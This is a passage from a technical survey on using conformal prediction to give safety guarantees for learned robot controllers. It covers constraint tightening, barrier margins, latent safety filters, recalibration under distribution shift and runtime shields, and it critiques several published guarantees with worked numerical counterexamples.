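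O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that this correspondence yields both the marginal guarantee and the beta distribution of the coverage. But it does not repair the derivation, because the scenario theorem they use also requires *r* to be fixed in advance. They criticise Lin and Bansal for setting *r* after observing all the samples.

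Calafiore extends the correspondence to more general ways of discarding samples but proves only an upper bound on the average probability of a violation. This bound is marginal, and Calafiore explicitly claims no sharper result for individual samples.

Coppola and Mazo published their note in February 2025, and nobody seems to have published a reply. In November of that year, Tabbara and colleagues repeated Lin and Bansal's construction without citing the note. Both papers that use the construction also give (N − m)/(N + 1) as a lower limit on the probability of a safe run, averaged over calibration sets, even though *m* comes from one particular set. The binomial argument does not justify this formula. For example, a cart that fails in 2 per cent of runs has a 13.5 per cent chance of completing 99 runs without a failure. If it does, then N = 99 and *m* = 0, and the formula puts the probability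 of a safe run at 99 per cent or more, when the true figure is 98.

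## Turning an error bound into a safety claim about the controlled system

A conformal bound of 30 centimetres makes the cart safer only if something uses it to choose or check commands. Engineers can subtract it from the predicted clearance, widen a reachable set by it, or use a similar bound as the margin in a barrier condition.

### Tightening the constraint

Suppose the model predicts that the cart will come no closer than 0.50 metres to the wall over the next two seconds. If the prediction is off by at most 0.30 metres at every step, the true distance never falls below 0.20 metres. The error bound holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so the cart stays at least 0.20 metres from the wall with at least that probability.

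Constraint tightening builds this subtraction into the planner, which must keep the predicted distance above 30 centimetres instead of above zero. If the bound weights early and late steps differently, the margin grows along the plan. In the earlier example, it grows from 1.2 centimetres at the first step to 30 centimetres at the last.

The usual setting is model predictive control. Every tenth of a second, the controller uses the learned model to find the best sequence of 20 commands that satisfies the constraint. It carries out the first command, measures the new state and searches again. Tightening changes only the constraint, so it works with any planner that can enforce one. *Uncertainty quantification and robustification of model-based controllers using conformal prediction* (Chee, Silva and colleagues, 2024) tightens the constraints in this way while the system is running.

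Planners that search over a learned model tend to select plans whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* therefore calibrates on whole planning problems, each with its own starting state, obstacles, goal and time limit. A problem's score is the largest gap between predicted and true states over all plans that succeed in the model. The method then shrinks the free space and the goal region by *q*, the conformal bound on this score. Any plan that solves the tightened problem in the model also solves the original problem in the model, so the score covers it. With the stated probability, the true trajectory stays within *q* of the predicted one and so avoids the obstacles and ends in the goal.

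Nobody can test every plan on a real robot, so in practice the method tests a finite selection. The proof doesn't cover plans outside that selection, and a planner that searches hard may find one with a larger error.

A controller that corrects deviations can use smaller margins than one that follows a fixed list of commands. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) plan the trajectory and the corrections together. They compute a tube around the trajectory, and the true states stay inside it as long as a bound on the one-step error holds. As with the earlier bounds for wet and dry floors, they scale this bound by a second network's error estimate, and the calibration gives more weight to nearby data. The planner can then prefer routes where the model is accurate and the tube is narrow. In simulations of a car with four state variables and a quadcopter with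 12, this was safer than using a fixed bound or none, especially outside the training data.

The theorem adds up the failure probabilities of all the steps in the plan. Each step contributes its chosen failure probability, an allowance for differences between the calibration data and the planned states, and another for the width of the tube. The first allowance depends on unknown error distributions, so designers cannot calculate the total from the calibration runs alone.

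### Widening the reachable sets

Conformal safety analysis, the method of *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, checks a controller that already exists:

1. Fix the learned model and the controller.
2. Compute from calibration runs an error bound for each step up to a horizon *K*, such that all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − α.
3. Sample *N* new starting states. From each one, run the controller in the model and surround every predicted state with all the states that lie within that step's bound.
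4. Find the share *p* of starting states for which none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

The calibration measures the error at step *t* directly, so the method doesn't need to pass worst-case errors through the model step by step, the way a verifier does when it widens its boxes.

The theorem states that for any δ between 0 and 1, a run of *K* steps is safe with a probability of at least

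(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and allows for the chance that the sampled starting states were unusually easy. The factor 1 − α accounts for runs that exceed the error bound, and 1 − δ accounts for samples so unusual that the square-root term is too small to correct for them.

The experiments used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 starting states, so the square-root term is 0.030. Even if every sampled state passes, the guaranteed probability is only 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83 per cent.

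This theorem assumes coverage from every fixed starting state, which ordinary calibration does not establish. (The printed premise concerns the probability that the sets avoid the unsafe states, but the argument needs the probability that the true trajectory stays inside the sets.) Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α removes the need for coverage from every fixed starting state. If at least 97 per cent of starting states pass and at most 10 per cent of runs break the bound, then at least 87 per cent of runs are safe, even if every broken bound falls on a state that passed. This figure is higher than 83 per cent because it does not multiply by the 95 per cent confidence in the sample, which remains a separate statement.

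The paper also trains controllers to do well on this check, using a method called ReCORS. ReCORS rewards task performance, penalises predicted sets that come close to unsafe states, and lengthens the horizon as training proceeds. A network estimates the error bounds during training, and the final check replaces these estimates with bounds from 1,000 calibration runs. The paper compares ReCORS with five other methods for training safe controllers in seven simulated experiments.

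| Experiment | Safety condition | Guarantee for the ReCORS controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | Pole within 0.2 radians of upright, cart within 2.4 m of the centre | High probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 s); the other methods have no useful guarantee after 20 steps (1 s) |
| Lane following | Within 0.7 m of the lane's centre and 45 degrees of its direction | Better than the other methods |
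| Drone in a vertical plane | Inside the area, limited tilt, clear of obstacles | Long horizon, matched by two methods whose drones barely move |
| Drone in three dimensions | The same | The same |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | At least 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle | Better than all but one method, whose drone stays in place |
| Car with 72 sensor readings | Clear of hazards and fragile objects | Better than the other methods |
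| Two-legged runner | Below a speed limit | Better, although two other methods scored higher on the task |

The drones that barely move show how easily a controller can be certified without doing anything useful. The theorem's guarantees also cover only short runs, although the ReCORS controllers rarely broke the safety conditions in later, much longer simulations.

### Using the bound as a barrier margin

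The robust barrier condition needs a margin at least as large as the model error. Hsu and Tsukamoto obtain this margin by conformal prediction. They score each calibration run by the largest difference during the run between the state's true rate of change and the modelled one. The controller then uses the resulting bound, *q*, as the margin. The earlier proof shows that the system stays in its safe set during any run whose error stays at or below *q*. The next run meets this condition, and is therefore safe, with a probability of at least 1 − α. The guarantee covers only the time *T* that the calibration runs lasted.

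They tested barrier functions and the corresponding Lyapunov functions on four simulated systems.

| System | Certificate | Horizon | Probability | Margin *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Lyapunov | 5 s | 90% | 0.196 |
| Cruise control | Barrier | 5 s | 95% | 0.102 |
| Car steering around an obstacle | Neural barrier | 10 s | 90% | 0.554 |
| Cart balancing a pole | Neural Lyapunov | 5 s | 95% | 0.144 |

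In all four cases, only the controllers with the margin met the safety or stability condition. The margins are in different units, so their sizes cannot be compared.

In the cruise-control test, the gap to the car ahead had to be at least the distance the following car covers in one second. The barrier function *h* is the spare distance beyond that, and γ is 2. The gradient of *h* has length √2, so the condition in the model becomes ḣ + 2h ≥ 0.144. The car therefore has to stop losing spare distance when it has 0.144/2 metres left, or only about 7 centimetres. In simulations from 30 starting states, the controller with the margin stayed safe. But 30 runs without a failure only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, so the test is too small to confirm the theorem's 5 per cent.

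The neural barrier function is trained by penalising violations of the condition at 10,000 sampled states, which does not prove that the condition holds at other states. Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest calibrating a second bound, s, on the largest violation in a run. If both bounds hold, *h* can fall below zero by at most s/γ. They multiply the two probabilities, which assumes that the bounds fail independently, so two 95 per cent bounds both hold with a probability of 90.25 per cent. Adding the failure probabilities instead gives at least 90 per cent without that assumption.

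### Premises that calibration does not supply

All three methods need runs that resemble the calibration runs, and each proof has other premises as well.

| Premise | Tightened constraint | Widened reachable sets | Barrier margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score covers the quantity in the proof | State error, for every plan the planner might choose | Error in every variable that the safety condition uses | Error in the rate of change |
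| The horizon matches | Calibration covers the whole plan and every new search | Calibration runs last *K* steps | Calibration runs last as long as the guarantee |
| The controller was fixed before calibration | The score must cover the planner's choices under the new constraint | The trained controller is fixed | The controller uses the margin, so it changes after calibration |
| A feasible action exists | Some plan meets the tightened constraint at every search | Not needed, because the controller already determines the action | Some permitted action meets the condition at every state on the way |

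A true error bound can be useless if it bounds the wrong quantity. Suppose the cart's predicted position alternates between one centimetre too far forward and one centimetre too far back, switching every tenth of a second. The position error never exceeds one centimetre, but the speed error is about 0.2 metres per second. A designer who used the one-centimetre bound in a barrier condition would have almost no protection.

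The horizon is a problem for model predictive control because the controller replans so often. It makes 600 plans for the cart in one minute, and a bound that holds for 95 per cent of plans allows the error to exceed it in 30 of them. The designers can either score each calibration run by the largest error in any of its 600 plans or give each plan a much smaller failure probability. Srinivasan and colleagues state one failure probability for a single plan and a larger one for a series of plans.

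Safety theorems often assume feasibility. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses model predictive control with conformal regions for uncertain surroundings, proves that the closed loop is safe if the optimisation has a solution at every time step. On a wet patch, the cart may get so close to the wall that even full braking gives a predicted clearance of only 20 centimetres. No plan then meets the 30-centimetre constraint, and the theorem does not determine what the cart should do.

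The failure probability in *Conformal Constraint Tightening* applies to all planning problems, including infeasible ones, for which the planner finds no plan. If the planner finds a plan for only half of the problems, a 5 per cent failure probability over all of them still allows 10 per cent of the executed plans to fail.

### When the model predicts in a latent space

The methods so far compare predicted and true states in physical units. World models that work from camera images usually predict a latent state *z* instead, a list of numbers into which an encoder network compresses each image. The model predicts the next *z* from the current one and the action. The natural error score is the distance between the predicted *z* and the one that the encoder computes from the next image.

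A bound on the latent error does not directly limit any physical error, because the scale of *z* is arbitrary. If the designers divide all the encoder's outputs by ten and adjust the other networks to match, every latent error shrinks tenfold while the cart behaves as before. To convert the bound into metres, they need a function *D* that recovers the distance to the wall from *z*, and a limit *M* on how much *D* changes per unit of *z*. A latent error of at most *q* then means the recovered distance is off by at most M·q. With q = 0.1 and M = 3 metres per unit, for example, this is 30 centimetres.

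Such a function may not exist, because the encoder can lose the quantity that matters, as in the earlier system with two coordinates. For example, if a blank white wall fills the camera's view, the image may be the same at 20 centimetres from the wall as at 40.

A latent safety filter makes its decisions in this space. It is a shield made of several learned parts, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe as follows. A classifier gives each latent state a score ℓ(z) that is negative for failures. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates a safety value,

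V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. (The training version also discounts the future.) *V* is the lowest score that the robot will reach even if it always takes the safest action, so a negative value means that it can no longer avoid failure. The filter predicts the result of each proposed action, lets the action through if the value there is above a small threshold, and otherwise hands control to a learned fallback policy.

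If the world model is wrong, the value is wrong too. In one example, the training data contained no images of a simulated car entering a forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen as the car drove into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Seo and colleagues try to catch such predictions by training several networks to predict the next latent state. If the networks disagree strongly about an action's result, their filter, UNISafe, treats that result as a failure, and the fallback policy learns to avoid it. They set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction, using held-out runs that resemble the training data.

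This calibration limits false alarms. For a new run from the same distribution, it guarantees with a chosen probability that disagreement stays below the threshold at most steps. It cannot guarantee that disagreement will exceed the threshold in an unfamiliar situation, because the calibration data contain no such situations.

The filter still helped in experiments. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 runs and tested each filter from 1,000 starting conditions.

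| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, also counting random variation as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

One run in five still failed with UNISafe. The results can also depend strongly on the threshold. In a car simulation where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43 per cent with a threshold 0.3 higher. The researchers also tested a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. They replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without uncertainty. They say their statistical guarantee covers only the detector of unfamiliar predictions,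 not the whole system.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

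The paper's own filter measures the latent error directly by comparing each prediction with the next encoded image. It draws a ball around the predicted latent state, enlarges the ball after large errors, and uses the lowest safety value it can find inside. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

They compared four filters on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each filter, they replayed 20 successful and 20 failed action sequences under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, or about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failed sequences as the best of the others. In a separate simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished.

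The accompanying theorem limits how often the latent error exceeds the radius of the ball, but the limit is loose. With the settings from the tomato experiment, it guarantees with 75 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56 per cent of the steps in a ten-second run. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. The fallback policy can also take actions absent from the calibration runs, which violates the theorem's exchangeability assumption.

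### Hazards that the sensors do not show

Comparing predictions with new images cannot reveal a hazard that never appears in the images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, but failed in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone.

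Classification accuracy was a poor indicator of this. A simple classifier identified overheating correctly in 87 per cent of the ordinary images and 97 per cent of the thermal ones. Kim and colleagues also estimated that ordinary images remove 22 per cent of the uncertainty about safety, and thermal images 80 per cent.

A safety filter can learn to avoid only the failures that are visible in its training images. In one simulation, a vehicle starts on a hot area and overheats if it stays too long, but it looks burnt in ordinary images only after it leaves. A filter trained on those images learned to stop the vehicle inside the hot area, where the images showed no failure. A filter trained with thermal images as well learned to drive the vehicle out before it overheated.

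The robot may need the extra sensor only during training. Another world model received ordinary images but was trained to reconstruct the thermal images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera. It had learned which action prevents overheating but could not determine how hot the wax was.

In another task, a failure was visible once it happened but hard to predict. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model with an additional touch sensor made this mistake once.

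The researchers then used the 50 spills to calibrate a shield that blocks a pour when the predicted spill probability is too high. This calibration compares predictions with visible spills, so it does not require converting latent errors into physical ones. They wanted the shield to let through at most 12 per cent of the action sequences that cause spills. To meet that limit, the camera-only shield had to block any pour with a predicted spill probability of 2 per cent or more, while the shield with the touch sensor could use a threshold of 24 per cent.

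In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each shield let 14 per cent of pours spill, which is consistent with the target for a sample of this size. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the shield with the touch sensor allowed 60 per cent of pours and the camera-only shield allowed 18 per cent.

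## When the controller changes the data

A conformal bound's guarantee applies to the next run only if that run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint distribution. Using the bound to set a new safety margin can violate this assumption, because the controller then behaves differently from the one that produced the calibration data.

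Suppose the cart's model ignores that the load slides forward under hard braking. In the calibration runs the cart brakes gently, and in 95 per cent of them the error in its deceleration stays below 0.1 m/s². The designers use 0.1 as the margin in the barrier condition. The controller now brakes harder near the wall, the load slides, and the error reaches 0.3 m/s². If they recalibrate and raise the margin to 0.3, the cart brakes harder still and the error may grow again, because each new margin changes how the controller brakes and therefore the data used to set the next margin.

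Hsu and Tsukamoto's safety theorem requires calibration runs from the same controller that later uses the margin. The designers would therefore have to know the margin before collecting the data used to compute it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a system in which ignoring this problem turns a controller that is always safe into one that always fails.

### A margin that causes the failure

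The state is a single number *x*, which is safe at or above zero, so the barrier function is h = x. Each run starts at a random point between 0 and 1 and lasts two seconds. The learned model predicts that *x* changes at the rate *u*, but the true rate is

ẋ = −(1 + x)u.

The model predicts the wrong sign for the action's effect, since a positive *u* actually lowers *x*. The model error, the true rate minus the predicted rate, is −(2 + x)u.

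1. During calibration, the controller always applies u = −0.3. The true state then grows at the rate 0.3(1 + x), so x(t) = (1 + x(0))·exp(0.3t) − 1. It never falls, and every calibration run is safe.
2. The size of the error is 0.3(2 + x), which is largest at the end of a run. It is 0.85 for a run that starts at 0 and 1.39 for one that starts at 1, with the other runs spread evenly between. The bound that covers 90 per cent of runs is r = 1.34.
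3. The slope of *h* is 1, so the robust barrier condition is u + γx ≥ r. With γ at 0.5, this means u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The new controller applies the permitted action closest to −0.3, which is u = 1.34 − 0.5x. For every *x* between 0 and 1, this action is positive.
4. In the true system, *x* now falls at the rate (1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x), which is at least 1.34 per second. Every run leaves the safe set within 0.75 seconds.

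The error bound should have held in 90 per cent of runs, but it holds in none. Even at the start of a run, the error is at least 2.5.

The margin causes the failure. With r = 0, the condition would have been u ≥ −0.5x. The controller would then never have applied a positive action inside the safe set, so *x* would never have fallen. A larger margin only makes *x* fall faster.

The example is extreme, because comparing the predictions with the calibration runs would show that the state rises where the model predicts a fall. But the conformal proof holds for any fixed model, and the margin measures only the size of the error. In a milder test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repeated Hsu and Tsukamoto's pendulum experiment with a cruder model. With a single calibration, the margin held in 98 per cent of runs, well above the 90 per cent target.

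### Recalibrating in rounds

The designers could collect new runs with the new controller, compute a new margin and repeat. Each margin would still come from the previous controller's runs, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for the change. They call the method adversarially robust conformal prediction, because it covers the worst change in the score up to a stated size. The new margin has to satisfy

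r_new ≥ q + b·D.

Here *q* is the conformal bound from the latest runs, and *D* is the largest difference between the old and new controllers' commands at any state. The constant *b* limits how much the largest error in a run can change per unit of *D*.

This works because, from the same starting state, a run under the new controller scores at most b·D higher than a run under the old one. The starting states come from the same distribution under both controllers, so if *q* covers 90 per cent of the old runs, *q* + b·D covers at least 90 per cent of the new ones. The method uses the stricter rank for *q*, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

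The allowance depends on the new controller, which depends on the new margin. This is manageable if the commands change gradually with the margin. The condition then becomes

r_new ≥ q + g·|r_new − r_old|,

where *g* limits how much the score can change per unit of margin. If *g* is below 1 and *q* is below the old margin, the smallest solution is (q + g·r_old)/(1 + g). With an old margin of 2, a bound of 1 and *g* at 0.5, the new margin is 1.33, of which 0.33 is the allowance. If *g* is below one third, the margins settle close to a value that matches the errors of its own controller.

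In the counterexample, a run that starts at x = 0 has an initial error of 2r. Raising the margin by 0.1 therefore raises this error by 0.2, so *g* is at least 2. No margin satisfies the condition, and the method would correctly issue no certificate.

The limit *b* is the difficult premise because it depends on how sharply the true system responds to changes in state and action, which is unknown. The worst-case formula for *b* also grows exponentially with the length of the run. Designers can estimate *b* from data, but this lowers the confidence in the result. The method also assumes that all runs stay in a bounded region, and it does not guarantee that the first controller is safe.

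Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves through a maze of 17 round obstacles. They ran 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. The target was for the margin to hold in 90 per cent of test runs. In the last round, a margin calibrated only once held in 66.8 per cent, and a margin recalibrated without the allowance held in 87.2 per cent. A margin recalibrated with the allowance held in 99.8 per cent, although it was only 6 per cent larger than the one calibrated once.

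All three controllers avoided every obstacle, while a controller with no margin failed in 73.8 per cent of runs. When an error exceeds its bound, the guarantee no longer holds, but a collision need not follow, because the condition allows for an error in the worst direction and most errors point elsewhere. The guarantee also applies only to each round separately. Each round's calibration had a 5 per cent chance of being unlucky, and these chances sum to 100 per cent over 20 rounds, so the theorem gives no joint guarantee for the whole series.

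The circular dependence between the margin and the data can also make the margin too large. In a test with a simulated drone, a large margin blocked parts of the route, so the drone kept stopping abruptly, and these stops increased the model error. When the margin was calibrated only once, the drone got stuck between the obstacles. Repeated recalibration produced a smaller margin that let the drone fly through.

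### Other agents that react

A car with a perfect model of its own motion still has to predict other road users, who respond to how it drives. Pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car may wait when the same car accelerates. In that case, data collected while the car drives slowly are of little use for predicting what pedestrians will do when it drives fast.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same allowance to this problem. In its simulation, a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the predictor assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking at a constant velocity. The planner keeps the car outside a circle around each predicted position. Calibrating the circle on pedestrians with no car near them gave a radius of 0.54, and circles of that size contained almost none of the later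 walks in full. Recalibrating without the allowance also failed almost completely in the early rounds, but coverage recovered as the radius settled. With the allowance, coverage stayed at or above the 90 per cent target throughout, and the radius settled at about 0.78.

This method needs a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car. It also needs an initial radius already known to be safe, and in practice that radius is very large.

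In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others and stayed safe under every calibration rule. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. A test among drones that avoid collisions can therefore fail to reveal a faulty bound.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate in rounds, but instead of adding an allowance, they mix each new bound with the old one. They stop when the bound barely changes. The bound is then valid for the behaviour it produces, but the method guarantees nothing before the rounds converge. They prove that the rounds converge if the bound and the road users' behaviour each respond weakly enough to the other.

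In the simulations, vehicles start around a circle and head for roughly opposite sides. Only one vehicle used conformal bounds in the two-vehicle runs, while all three did in the three-vehicle runs. A miss is a single prediction whose error exceeds the bound, and a success is a run in which the vehicle reaches its goal in time without a collision.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Misses (target 10%) | Success |
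|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bound | 43% | – | 57% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated in rounds | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

Calibrating only once made the bound far too wide with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the bound was much too narrow. The designers could not have corrected this with a fixed safety factor unless they knew in advance whether the bound would be too wide or too narrow.

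Stopping when the bound appears to settle can be premature. In Binny and Dixit's three-vehicle test without retraining, the bound seemed to have converged after four rounds but began to change again when they continued. The bound's miss rate was 11 per cent, slightly above the target, and this rate is calculated over single predictions, not whole runs.

### Weighting the calibration runs

If the designers know how the new runs differ from the calibration runs, they can correct for the difference without collecting more data. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration run by a density ratio, which is the probability of the run's situation in use divided by its probability during calibration.

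The earlier example had 990 dry runs with errors of one centimetre and ten wet runs with errors of 40 centimetres. If the cart moves to a warehouse where one run in ten is wet, each wet run gets a weight of 10 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 10. Each dry run gets 90 per cent divided by 99 per cent, or about 0.91. The dry runs then carry 90 per cent of the total weight, so the 95 per cent bound rises from one centimetre to 40.

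With the right weights, the bound again holds for the next run with at least 95 per cent probability. This requires that wet floors produce the same errors in both warehouses, and that every situation that occurs in use could also have occurred during calibration. If oily floors occur in use but were impossible during calibration, their ratio is infinite, and no weight on the other runs can represent them.

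Designers usually have to estimate the ratios, and errors in the estimates reduce the coverage. They can calculate the ratios exactly in one case, when the policy changes but the environment does not. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case, where the ratio for an action is the probability that the new policy chooses it divided by the probability that the old policy does. If the old policy braked hard in 10 per cent of cases and the new one does so in 30 per cent, hard braking gets a weight of 3.

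This works only for policies that choose at random among actions. In the counterexample, the old controller always applied −0.3, and the new one never applies it in the safe states where runs start, so the old runs contain no information about the new actions. Long runs are also difficult because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 20 steps gives a run a weight of 38, so a few runs can determine the bound.

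Prinster and colleagues also warn against calculating a bound for many candidate policies and deploying the one that looks best, because its bound may look good by luck. Their own method starts from a policy known to be safe and caps the ratio between the new policy and the safe one. It raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimated risk, corrected for limited data, exceeds the user's limit. They prove that this controls the expected loss if the result does not depend too strongly on any single calibration case. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and designing biological molecules, so its value for controlling physical systems is still an open question.

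The planner of Srinivasan and colleagues weights calibration data without using density ratios. A calibration point at distance *d* from the planned state and action gets the weight ρ^d, where the designers choose ρ between 0 and 1, so nearby data count most. Because these weights do not exactly correct the shift, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the total variation distance between the error distributions at the calibration point and the planned point. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

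To bound the loss, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error distribution changes by at most λ per unit of distance. The loss at a planned point is then at most 2λ times the weighted average distance to the data. If λ is 0.1 and that distance is 0.25, the guarantee loses up to 5 percentage points. These losses add up over the 15 steps of their plans. If the chosen failure probabilities total 10 per cent and each step loses 5 points, the guarantee falls to 15 per cent. A sudden change in the error distribution, such as at the edge of a wet patch, violates the assumption.

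The planner did better in tests than this calculation suggests. In one test, a simulated car had to cross a region that had different dynamics and was missing from the training data. The planner got the car to its goal in all ten runs, while a version with the same error bound in every direction failed once and a planner without margins failed twice. With a simulated quadcopter, the planner succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four without margins. But in another car test, the errors exceeded the bound when the car first entered the unfamiliar region, and returned within it only after the planner had added new observations to its calibration data.

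### Adapting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about the shift. It gives up the guarantee for the next run and controls the share of misses over a long period. After each step, the method checks whether the last bound held and adjusts the failure level *a* that it uses for the next one:

a(k+1) = a(k) + η(α − e(k)).

Here α is the target, η is a small step size, and e(k) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.01, a miss lowers *a* by 0.0095, which widens the next bound. Each step without a miss raises *a* by 0.0005.

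The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After *N* steps, the total change in *a* is η times the difference between Nα and the number of misses, so

share of misses = α + (a(0) − a(N))/(ηN).

The level *a* cannot move far below 0 or above 1. If it falls to 0 or below, the method returns an infinite bound, which cannot miss, so *a* rises again. If it reaches 1, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so *a* falls. The last term therefore shrinks as *N* grows. If *a* starts at 0.05, the share of misses after 1,000 steps is at most 5.6 per cent, whatever the errors were.

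The long-run guarantee gives very little protection in a single run. Suppose the cart makes ten predictions a second and has no misses for 90 seconds. The level *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.5. If the floor then changes, there can be 53 misses in a row before the bound becomes infinite. The cart would be unprotected for more than five seconds, even though the long-run guarantee still holds. Once the bound is infinite, no command satisfies the tightened constraint, and the controller needs another rule for choosing one.

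The update is also the same for every miss, whether the bound is wrong by a millimetre or a metre. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this severity-blindness in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. They multiply e(k) by 1 + βc, where *c* is the cost of any safety violation at that step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a weight. With β at 10 and a cost of 0.5, a miss lowers *a* by 0.0595 instead of 0.0095, so the bound widens much faster.

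Wu and colleagues prove limits on the long-run frequency of violations and on their average cost. In their experiments, both frequency and cost were lower than with the standard method. These limits suit violations that the system can survive, such as a drone briefly leaving its corridor. They are much less useful if the first violation is a crash that ends the run.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

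A detector can detect situations unlike the calibration data and switch to a fallback controller. As with the filter of Seo and colleagues, a conformal threshold computed from ordinary runs limits only the rate of false alarms.

A detector that ignores its sensors and raises the alarm at random in 5 per cent of runs meets a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, but it misses 95 per cent of unfamiliar runs. Detectors that use their sensors can miss them too, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. To calibrate the miss rate, designers need examples of what the detector has to catch, such as the recorded failures Feldman and colleagues use. The guarantee then covers only new failures from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

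A detector that checks only states may raise the alarm too late. In the counterexample, the calibration runs visited every state from 0 to about 2.6. After the controller changes, the state starts in the same range and falls, so the detector finds nothing unusual until *x* drops below zero, when the system is already unsafe. A detector that also checks the action could raise the alarm at once, because the calibration data contain only u = −0.3.

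An alarm helps only if the fallback is safe from the state in which it takes over. In the counterexample, returning to u = −0.3 would be enough, since *x* would start to rise. But if the cart is moving at 2 m/s on a wet patch, one metre from the wall, when the alarm comes, even full braking is too late.

### A shift with no assumed limit

Some shifts have nothing to do with the controller. *When Environments Shift* lists changes in traffic density, road visibility and social norms. If the designers can put an upper limit on the size of such a shift, they can adjust the bound in advance. For example, if the total variation distance between the old and new scores is at most 0.03, a bound with 95 per cent coverage keeps at least 92 per cent. To restore 95 per cent, the designers can calibrate for 98 per cent, which means using the 98th of 99 scores instead of the 95th.

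The figure of 0.03 can't come from the calibration runs, because they took place before the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make the same criticism of robust methods that assume a known set of possible distributions. In their counterexample, every calibration score is below 1.4 and every later score is above 2.5, so the distance is 1, the largest possible value, and subtracting it leaves no guaranteed coverage.

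Without a limit on how much conditions can change, no finite bound calculated from the old data is guaranteed to hold on the next run. Suppose two warehouses have identical floors during calibration, and their carts produce the same 99 scores. The owner of the second warehouse then coats the floor with a material that was not in any calibration run. A method that uses only the scores returns the same bound for both warehouses, and the error on the new coating can exceed any finite bound it returns. Adaptive conformal inference would still meet its long-run average coverage target in the second warehouse, but it widens the bound only after an error exceeds it, and the first such error may cause a collision.

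## Runtime shields: checking each action before it is carried out

A certificate calibrated on one controller may fail for its successor, because the new controller produces different data. With a shield, engineers leave the learned controller unverified and certify the component that decides whether to allow each action, so the proof covers any controller used with the same shield.

### From Simplex to safety filters

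*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast one, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late, so the result is correctly sorted whatever the fast program does.

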